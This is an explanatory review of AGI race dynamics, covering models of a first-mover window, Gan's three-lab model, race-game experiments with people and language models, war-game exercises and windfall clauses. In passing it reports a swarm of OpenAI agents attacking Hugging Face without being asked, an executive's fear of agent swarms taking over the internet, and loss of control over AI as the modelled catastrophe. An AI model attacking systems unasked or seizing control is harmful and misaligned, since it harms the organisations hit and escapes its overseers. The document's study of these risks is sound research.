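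If Mateusz is right, the race looks worse, because AI might still be able to destabilize or take over civilization without letting either country dominate the other. The winner could face the full danger of losing control of its AI, with much less chance of lasting power. Even if nobody lost control, the two countries could end up in a Cold War-like standoff with more dangerous weapons.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies much better to countries than to companies. A lab can make a fortune from AGI in a slow takeoff without a decisive military advantage, so for labs a large prize depends less on a short window. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker cares most about survival, which may not be true of an impatient executive who has already sold shares.

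Countries also have options besides racing and signing a treaty. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival getting AGI first. That would raise the value of second place and give the country less reason to hurry.

### How long the window might be

Nobody has observed such a window, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns how fast AI would improve after AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would be more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also cite the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who expect about a century of progress in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace,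 a three-month window would contain two and a half years of ordinary progress.

Skeptics such as Fearon expect factories and institutions to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence could develop slowly enough for societies to adapt, or could arrive in an intelligence explosion. Gan's illustrative takeoff takes 18 months. Mateusz points out that we don't know what conditions AI would need to keep improving itself, or where the improvement would stop.

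Even if we knew how fast takeoff would be, we wouldn't know the length of the window, because people might keep control throughout a fast takeoff or lose it early in a slow one. They could also lose control before anyone had built AGI, which would leave the winner no window.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In September, Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's fear about how soon a disaster could happen, not a measurement, and people might still regain control afterward.

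The winner can also affect how long the window lasts. It could stop its AI from building a successor, or keep its first AGI away from the public while researchers study it. Bostrom thinks a pause at this point would achieve more than an earlier one, because researchers could test the real system and get its help. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. But a lab that pauses alone can do so only until a rival catches up, which may happen sooner.

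With so much uncertainty, a team may race because of what it hopes. Suppose a founder believes that control is impossible and that the window will last either three months or five years. If the expected loss from racing is 60, as in the top row of the table, the founder should race if they think the chance of five years is above 54 percent. Two founders with the same evidence could easily disagree about whether the chance is that high, and the one who wants to race has a motive to believe the window will be longer.

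Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants in a series of RAND crisis exercises gave different advice depending on how much time they thought the American government had to respond to an AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. So a government that thinks the window is short may act before checking whether it is.

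A precise forecast could create a different problem. Abraham and colleagues point out that cooperation breaks down when two rivals in a prisoner's dilemma know exactly how many rounds they will play. Both race in the last round because neither can be punished afterward. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

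## An estimate of how much the prize speeds up three competing labs

Gan's model of competing labs is an attempt to estimate how much the prize speeds labs up, whereas most of the examples so far used invented numbers to show only the direction of its effect. In the model, three evenly matched labs each try to get through the takeoff period first. When they race, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same speed, and they chose the speed that was best for them jointly, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

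The first pair of numbers is an assumption. Gan took both from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered them "for the sake of example". The second pair comes from the model, as does the estimate of how much of the difference is due to the prize.

### Computing power and speed

A lab can use its chips to serve customers, build more capable models or make its models safer. At full speed, half of its computing power goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The safety share is fixed, so a lab decides only how to split the rest between customers and capability research. It makes this decision once for the whole takeoff.

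A lab that halves its research share finishes only four months later, in 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short partly because a lab needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast, so the last few chips add little speed. Every lab's computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan calculates that the delay would be seven and a half months if computing power didn't grow.

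### What an extra month buys

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of control over AI. Some of the danger comes from running a capable AI system and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a more capable one and doesn't depend on how slowly the lab gets there. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger, and a year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent.

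Delay therefore helps and hurts. Safety researchers learn more before each stage arrives, but people also spend longer living with dangerous models.

Gan measures the danger by adding up the monthly hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe that month if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a total of 1.39, because 1 − exp(−1.39) = 0.75.

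Let *V*, the value of a month, be the percentage by which total hazard falls if takeoff lasts a month longer. At racing speed, the extra safety knowledge removes 10.8 percent of the hazard and the extra exposure adds 2.6 percent, so *V* is a little over 8 percent. One more month would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. *V* is smaller at slower speeds because safety research has already removed most of the danger.

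### How the prize depends on arrival dates

Each lab has a business that it keeps whether or not it wins the race, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much as that business. If the business is worth 1, the winner ends up with 4 and each of the others with 1. A catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

The first lab to finish takeoff doesn't necessarily win the prize. Its odds depend on its head start and on the contest sensitivity, *k*, which Gan sets at 0.075 per month. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by

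exp(0.075 × 12) ≈ 2.5

A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. If *k* were zero, the winner would be random regardless of arrival dates, and if it were very large, the first to arrive would always win.

A four-month lead over a single rival gives a 57 percent chance of winning, so the contest is far from winner-take-all. That chance is about the same as the leader's share in the earlier example where capability doubled once a year.

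### When a lab stops hurrying

If all three labs are level, one that arrived a month earlier would collect its reward a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent of the reward at a discount rate of 3 percent a year.

A month's head start would also raise the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent. On a prize of 3, that gain of 1.7 points is worth 0.05. The lab was expecting 2 in total, from its business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize, so its expected reward rises by 2.5 percent. Altogether, the month is worth 2.75 percent to the lab.

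But by speeding up, the lab also makes a catastrophe more likely. It produces only a third of the total hazard, so if it alone arrives a month earlier, it adds *V*/3 to the danger. All three labs would suffer from this, but the lab counts only its own loss. The hazard externality is the two-thirds of the loss that falls on the other labs.

The lab keeps speeding up until the added danger to itself cancels the gain:

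*V*/3 = 0.25 + 2.5, so *V* = 8.25 percent

For any number of labs, *N*, the condition is

*V* = *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate and *p* is the prize's share of everything the labs could own at the end. Here *p* is 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or one half. The 8.25 percent has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the reward sooner | *r* | 0.25 |
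| Ignoring the danger to the other labs | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| Better odds of winning the prize | *k*(*N* − 1)*p* | 7.5 |
| Total | | 8.25, or about 8.3 |

If a common rule made all three labs finish a month earlier, none would be more likely to finish first, and together they would bear all the added danger. They would stop speeding up once *V* reached 0.25 percent. A racing lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay removes at least 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they decided together.

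### The race and the alternatives

The table gives the speeds that follow. In the second row, the labs still choose separately but a lottery decides who gets the prize.

| | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Lottery for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
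| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A lab that devotes 0.06 percent of its computing power to research does almost no research at the start. But if computing power doubles every six months, the lab has about 2,900 times as much after 69 months, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a racing lab devotes to research at the beginning. The result therefore depends on chip supplies growing at that pace for nearly six years, which is hard to believe.

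The last row may be closer to what American labs could achieve without China's cooperation. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. If the delay can last no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still close to 50% under the best common rule.

Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' own expected rewards and ignores everyone else's losses. So even selfish labs would want to go much more slowly if the rule bound them all, since one lab slowing down alone achieves much less.

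A smaller prize would also slow the labs. Suppose the prize were worth 1 instead of 3, so that the winner got twice as much as each loser instead of four times as much. With the same contest sensitivity, the labs would put about 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. Halving the sensitivity instead would have nearly the same effect. Doubling it would push research up to 95 percent, the most possible if a lab keeps 5 percent for safety, and raise the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

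### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe compared with a common rule. Gan gets two very different answers for how much of that increase is due to the contest for the prize, depending on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first.

| | Each lab counts only its own loss | Each lab counts the full harm from its speed |
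|---|---|---|
| An early arrival improves the odds | *V* = 8.25%, catastrophe 75% | *V* = 2.75%, catastrophe 33% |
| Lottery for the prize | *V* = 0.75%, catastrophe 12% | *V* = 0.25%, catastrophe 6% |

If a lottery replaces the contest first, the chance falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total 69-point drop. But if the labs already count all the harm they do, the lottery lowers the chance only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the total drop.

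The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm from its speed acts as if every reason to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong. Removing the contest therefore removes a motive that ignoring the harm had tripled. If strict liability laws already made labs pay for the full harm, the contest would matter much less.

Gan also reports 65 percent, the average of the figures for the two orders. Averaging is a reasonable way to split the credit, but no actual policy would produce that figure. Someone deciding whether to shrink the prize in December 2026, when labs bear little of the harm they might cause to others, should look at the figure for removing the contest first.

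### How the fit works

Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then chose the contest sensitivity, *k*, that would make them do so, rather than estimating it from evidence about how markets reward an early arrival. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore a remainder. If labs refuse a month's delay that would save 8.3 percent, and impatience and the externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of that, the contest has to explain the rest.

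Labs might instead hurry because they don't believe in the danger. At a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a month's delay at racing speed would save only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that labs would demand without any contest. They would put more than half of their computing power into research even if a lottery decided the prize. The fit fails this way whenever the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent.

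Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan points out that the chance should be higher if a full-speed takeoff happens, which the surveys don't assume. But a lab's behavior depends on what its own leaders believe, and nobody knows whether they would put the chance at 10 percent or 75.

Gan also tries a chance of 25 percent, which the common rule lowers to about 4 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second. This averages 44 percent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

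The assumed research share matters less. In the companion paper, Gan compares it with real spending. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 62 percent of spending on computing power in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers, though these include serving free users and some safety work. If racing labs put 75 percent into research, the fitted sensitivity rises from 0.075 to 0.082 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 79 percent. When Gan removes the contest first, it still accounts for about 92 percent of the gap.

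For a slowdown to help, safety research also has to be productive. If researchers learned nothing, a longer takeoff would only add months of danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. To estimate how quickly safety knowledge grows, Gan starts with the AI Futures Project's guess that government limits on risk could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff.

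If safety research were a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the labs' original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would respond by speeding up, raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the chance back up to 66 percent.

### Short takeoffs

The fit also fails if a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. With a nine-month takeoff, the exposure from a month's delay is 6.4 percent instead of 2.6, while the benefit from extra safety knowledge is barely larger. A lab whose rivals put half of their computing power into research would do better by nearly stopping or by going as fast as it could than by matching them, so no value of *k* makes all three settle at 50 percent.

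This is a serious gap, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months. Gan works around it by holding the sensitivity at 0.075 and letting the research share change. Labs then race at the maximum of 95 percent when a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, and at 33 percent when it lasts 36 months. They hurry more in shorter takeoffs because delay adds less safety. The pressure would be greater still if a faster takeoff also made a given lead more decisive.

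Gan leaves out the short window because he assumes the danger ends when takeoff does, so a lab that gets through takeoff safely keeps its reward for good. He also leaves out what labs earn from customers along the way. A lab that moved chips from research to customers could sell more today, so it would have less to lose by slowing down. And because each lab chooses its speed only once, it can't slow down after seeing a rival do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that respond to each other, a high enough danger rules out perpetual racing, whereas Gan's labs race at a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

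### More labs

With the prize and the value of each lab's business unchanged, adding labs to Gan's model speeds up the race.

| Number of labs | *V* at which a lab stops hurrying | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |

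Adding a fourth lab gives each existing lab one more rival to take the prize from. Each lab also ignores more of the harm from its speed, three-quarters instead of two-thirds.

These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger by itself, so at any given speed, four labs together are as dangerous as three, and each contributes less. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that each new lab adds its own full share of danger. The contest's effect on each lab is then strongest with three labs and weaker with four or five, so each may do less research. Total danger still rises with every lab added, from one to five.

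In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Each firm splits its share between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When there are more firms, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

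They also find a critical number of firms above which a firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. With fewer firms, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms race despite the expected harm "because other firms are racing." A firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it raced, as in Tan's cancellation effect.

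Giving every firm more resources, such as chips, always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. But when there are more firms than the critical number, it makes a disaster more likely. Gan's model can't produce this result because it fixes the share that goes to safety.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make a firm delay deploying AI to learn from a rival's experiments. Firms are more likely to rush to deploy too early when their technologies are similar, and the leading labs seem closer to that case.

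### If every lab published its findings at once

In Gan's model, requiring every lab to publish each capability finding immediately would also end the race, without a rule on speed. All three would work from the same knowledge and finish takeoff on the same day. Research could no longer improve a lab's odds, so the 7.5 percent would disappear.

Publishing would also remove the hazard externality. A lab that keeps its findings secret gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but bears only a third of the harm. If it publishes, its work brings all three labs forward, but only by a third as much, because the other two contribute nothing extra. The lab then gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the harm, so it weighs them as the whole industry would. The labs settle at the speed of the common rule, with an average research share of 0.06 percent.

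The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about money. A lab that did capability research in the open would pay for all the computing power but share the results with its competitors. Gan's labs lose no income when they take chips away from customers, so they lack this additional reason to hold back.

In practice, publication would fall short of the ideal. A lab that published six months late would keep a six-month head start, which at Gan's sensitivity would multiply its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. It could also keep its most valuable findings private. And foreign labs could read whatever it published, so American labs might stop racing one another but help Chinese labs catch up. For that reason, the AI Futures Project would require American labs to publish their safety research now, but recommends publishing all AI research only as part of an international deal. Even with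 only safety research covered, a lab that had to publish its experiments might avoid running them on its best methods, where the results would be most useful.

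## What people and AI models do in race experiments

The labs in Gan's model respond to the prize exactly as his formulas specify, but real people may not. Researchers can't run the race to AGI several times to find out, so they have used a simple game in which players choose each round between developing a technology safely and developing it faster.

### The game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, set out the original version. Two teams race to complete a number of development steps, and in each round a team plays either Safe or Unsafe. An Unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast. In each round, the teams also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and a Safe team pays 1 for its precautions. Its earnings in a round are therefore:

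| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Team plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The first team to finish also wins a large prize, *B*, which the two split if they tie. But a team that always plays Unsafe has a chance *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays Unsafe half the time, the chance is half as large.

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to calculate which strategies would spread in a hypothetical population of 100 companies that tend to copy whoever is earning more per round. This method doesn't assume that any company works out the best strategy.

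When the finish is near, *B* matters much more than the market. Two Safe teams get half of *B* each. Two Unsafe teams also get half each, but 1.5 times as fast, if they avoid a setback. The teams are therefore better off both being Safe when 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* is above 33 percent.

Safe play spreads only when the risk is much larger, because it has to earn more than Unsafe play against an even mix of Safe and Unsafe rivals. A Safe team gets half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. An Unsafe team gets the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, both 1.5 times as fast, for a total of 2.25 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. Safe play therefore earns more only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone ends up playing Unsafe, although they would all earn more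 by playing Safe.

The table compares this with a five-team race and with a race whose finish is so distant that the market matters much more than *B*.

| | Companies earn more if all play Safe | Safe play spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Near finish, two teams | *p* above 33% | *p* above 78% |
| Near finish, five teams | *p* above 33% | *p* above 94% |
| Distant finish, two teams | *p* above 50% | *p* above 25% |

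Five teams are worse than two because a single Unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the Safe ones.

In the distant race, a conditional strategy spreads that starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Two teams using it earn 1 each per round. Against an Unsafe rival, a conditional team earns about 2, because it soon plays Unsafe too. Its total against the even mix is 3, compared with 4 × (1 − *p*) for an Unsafe team, which gives the 25 percent threshold. The formula favors the conditional team because it leaves out that team's setbacks, even when the team plays Unsafe nearly all the time.

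Between 25 and 50 percent, the companies would earn more if they all took risks, so Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking. But they count only the companies' earnings, not harm to anyone outside the race.

They also tried a setback that makes the rival lose its earnings too. When the finish was near, this made almost no difference, because a Safe team that has lost the race has very little left to lose. The loser would have far more to lose in the shared catastrophes that Tan and others model.

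For AI labs, large revenue from today's products makes the race more like the distant race, and a belief that AGI is only a year away makes it more like the near one. Labs also don't all watch one another equally. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 companies in which a few companies had many connections and most had only a few. Unsafe play became less common at almost every level of risk, whereas giving every company the same small number of neighbors changed little. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through its best-connected members. However, only a handful of labs are at the front of the AGI race, so the result may not apply to them.

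### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and most of the rest ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each played one race against an anonymous stranger and earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, at £2 per 100 points.

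A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The earnings in each round were the same as in Han and colleagues' model. The race had no finish line and lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they were level.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

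The table gives a player's expected points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both play Safe | Both play Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum chance of a setback is 60 or 90 percent, two players do best together by always playing Safe. But a player can do better by playing Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that single Unsafe round wins the race by half a step. Even in the 90 percent group, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

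From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. People were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be.

The difference between the 10 percent group and the others is weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added that group after seeing the first results and recruited a different mix of people. About 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

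### Why attitude to risk mattered so little

Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. Players who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

Playing Safe also carried risk. A player who chose it avoided the setback but might get 5 points instead of 59 if the rival played Unsafe. Since the race could end after any round from the fifth on, a player who had fallen half a step behind couldn't count on having time to catch up. Someone who disliked risk therefore had reasons to choose either option, and which was stronger depended on what the rival was doing.

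The results fit this explanation. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

Some pairs may have been more inclined to play Unsafe from the start, which would make the players look as if they were copying each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs, the link between a player's choice and the rival's last choice was about half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

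The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is even weaker. If both players had just played Safe, being a step further ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. The effect also disappeared among players who had just played Unsafe. The findings about rivals and race position all came from analyses the researchers chose after their original predictions had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

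Such an experiment would also need to vary the prize. Everyone in this one raced for 100 points, so it can't show how much Unsafe play the prize caused. Unsafe choices also earned more in every round, so some people might have made them without a prize. Giving the loser nothing in some races and 40 points in others would test whether a larger gap between first and second place makes people take more risks. Hill and Stein came closer to isolating the effect of competition by telling only some biologists about a rival, but the projects were imaginary.

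The prize was also worth only £2, and nobody could become famous or powerful by winning an anonymous race. People who want fame or power might take more risks to get it. But people may be much more careful with a company they have spent ten years building than with £2.

Unsafe players in the game also risked only their own earnings, so they had little moral reason to hold back. And a player could avoid the setback by losing, which would not protect them from a shared catastrophe. In the 90 percent group, someone who played Safe once and then matched an Unsafe rival move for move would finish half a step behind with about 17 points after nine rounds, while the winner could expect only about 12.

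### Language models in the same game

AI agents already do much of the leading labs' research, so they may face choices between speed and safety themselves. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with the same prize of 100 and 1.0 or 1.5 steps per round. Each model played against copies of itself. Most were small, cheap models, and none was among the strongest available in December 2026.

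Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. Only GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average.

The table shows how often the OpenAI and Google models played Unsafe at each level of risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

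| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, which people had barely done. Claude Opus 5 changed even more, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its 33 percent average therefore comes from switching between two extremes, not from moderate caution throughout. Switching this way suits a model that is playing itself, because its rival will make the same switch.

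People also differed from one another far more than copies of a model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races by the players' moves and positions, they found eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among people, but three accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races. One reason is that each model's players are copies given nearly the same instructions, whereas the people were 340 different individuals. If several labs relied on the same model, their decisions about safety could also become more alike.

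The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players mattered most, and the rival's last move hardly mattered. For two of the Gemini models, the level of risk mattered most.

Instructions had a much larger effect than any of this. Pham and colleagues told some models how much the executive they were playing liked risk, on a six-step scale from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The gambles that people chose before the race had barely predicted how they would play. A lab's AI agents might therefore be careful or reckless depending on a sentence in their instructions.

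It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, an older, smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and a strategy's expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Its play could also change when the story around the game changed but the rules did not. Stronger models would probably do better on such a test, but without one, it's hard to tell whether an Unsafe choice is a deliberate gamble or an arithmetic mistake. A model might also choose Safe partly because it has learned to prefer anything labeled "safe".

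### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. The table shows how often the models played Unsafe, averaged over the three levels of risk.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Han and colleagues' model implies that Unsafe play should become more common with more rivals. GPT-5.4-nano's jump in Unsafe play from two companies to three fits that, but neither AI model played Unsafe more often with five companies than with four. The two-company races also came from a separate set of tests. Adding companies also changed the earnings in each round and lengthened the instructions, so the differences may not be due to the number of rivals.

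When the instructions didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent of the time when it was last. This looks like the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han described in people. But when the instructions described a bold executive, leaders played Unsafe more often (63 percent) than those in last place (50 percent). Playing Unsafe moves a company into the lead, so the leaders in those races may just have been the copies that had already taken the most risks. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from any of these races whether being behind causes risk-taking.

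### Simulation exercises

Older evidence comes from longer games in which people play governments and companies, and can bargain, spy and change their minds. Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which represent governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said they had tried hard to shorten it but that "it just doesn't work".

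Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. They reported that races tended to destabilize the simulated world and that cybersecurity was important. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

These games include the shared dangers and the struggle for power that the £2 experiment lacks. But their designers decided how dangerous racing would be, so a bad ending partly reflects the rules. The evidence is also limited to what the organizers remembered and thought important. They didn't run matching games with a smaller prize to see whether the teams slowed down.

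More recent exercises mostly test how governments would respond to a crisis. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion of an emergency that has already begun. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. Such officials might have to decide whether to slow a race down, but the heads of AI labs now decide how fast to go, and no published experiment has included them.

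## Proposals to change the prize or the pace

A lab gains by hurrying when the added chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in payoff between first and second place, exceeds the lab's expected loss from the added danger. Most proposals for slowing the race change one of these terms. Sharing the winnings reduces the difference in payoff, and penalties make a lab bear more of the loss it risks causing. A speed limit that binds every lab prevents any of them from improving its chance of winning by hurrying.

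### Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing. To test whether the clause would also make a race safer, Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams trade safety for speed.

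Bova and colleagues keep enmity, *e*, the 0-to-1 measure of how bad a company considers a rival's victory, and add the pledge, τ, which is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. They also add a donation enmity, *w*, which measures on the same scale how bad a company considers it that the money goes to good causes instead of to itself. If the AI is safe, the payoffs are:

| | No clause | With a clause |
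|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 | 1 − τ*w* |
| Each loser | 1 − *e* | (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *w*) |

The companies then behave as if enmity had shrunk to

*e* × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ*w*)

The winner's safety is its lead divided by this smaller enmity. In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2 and the enmity was 0.5. Suppose both teams now sign a windfall clause and *w* is 0.2, which means they quite like the causes that would get the money.

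| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Stronger team's expected payoff | Weaker team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Two-thirds | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The stronger team does better by giving away two-thirds of its prize, because sharing makes it certain to have a prize. Bova and colleagues find that such a prize-sharing clause is often possible when no company has a clear lead, and that companies gain most from it when the race is most dangerous. They also find that companies rarely want to back out once they learn how capable their rivals are.

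A company with a big lead has less reason to sign. If its lead is at least as large as enmity, it can already win with full safety, so the clause would only take money from it. The choice of causes also matters, because if the companies considered the donations as bad as a disaster, *w* would be 1 and the clause wouldn't make anyone more careful. A clause that let each winner pick its own causes could have this problem, since the losers might dislike them.

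Bova and colleagues suggest making the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs. No company then has to give up money while its rivals keep theirs, though a single holdout can block the scheme. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. OpenAI also set a discouraging precedent in 2025 by dropping its profit cap well before the cap could have cost any investor much.

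The model also assumes a prize the winner can divide, such as money or market share, so it doesn't cover founders racing for control.

### How much the loser would have to get

Tan calculates how much of the prize the second team would have to receive before the race stopped pushing teams to deploy AGI at an expected loss. In his model, a safe AGI is worth *V*, the chance that it is safe is π, each team loses *D* if it isn't, and deploying it costs *I*. The loser's share has to be at least

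(1 − π)*D* ÷ (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

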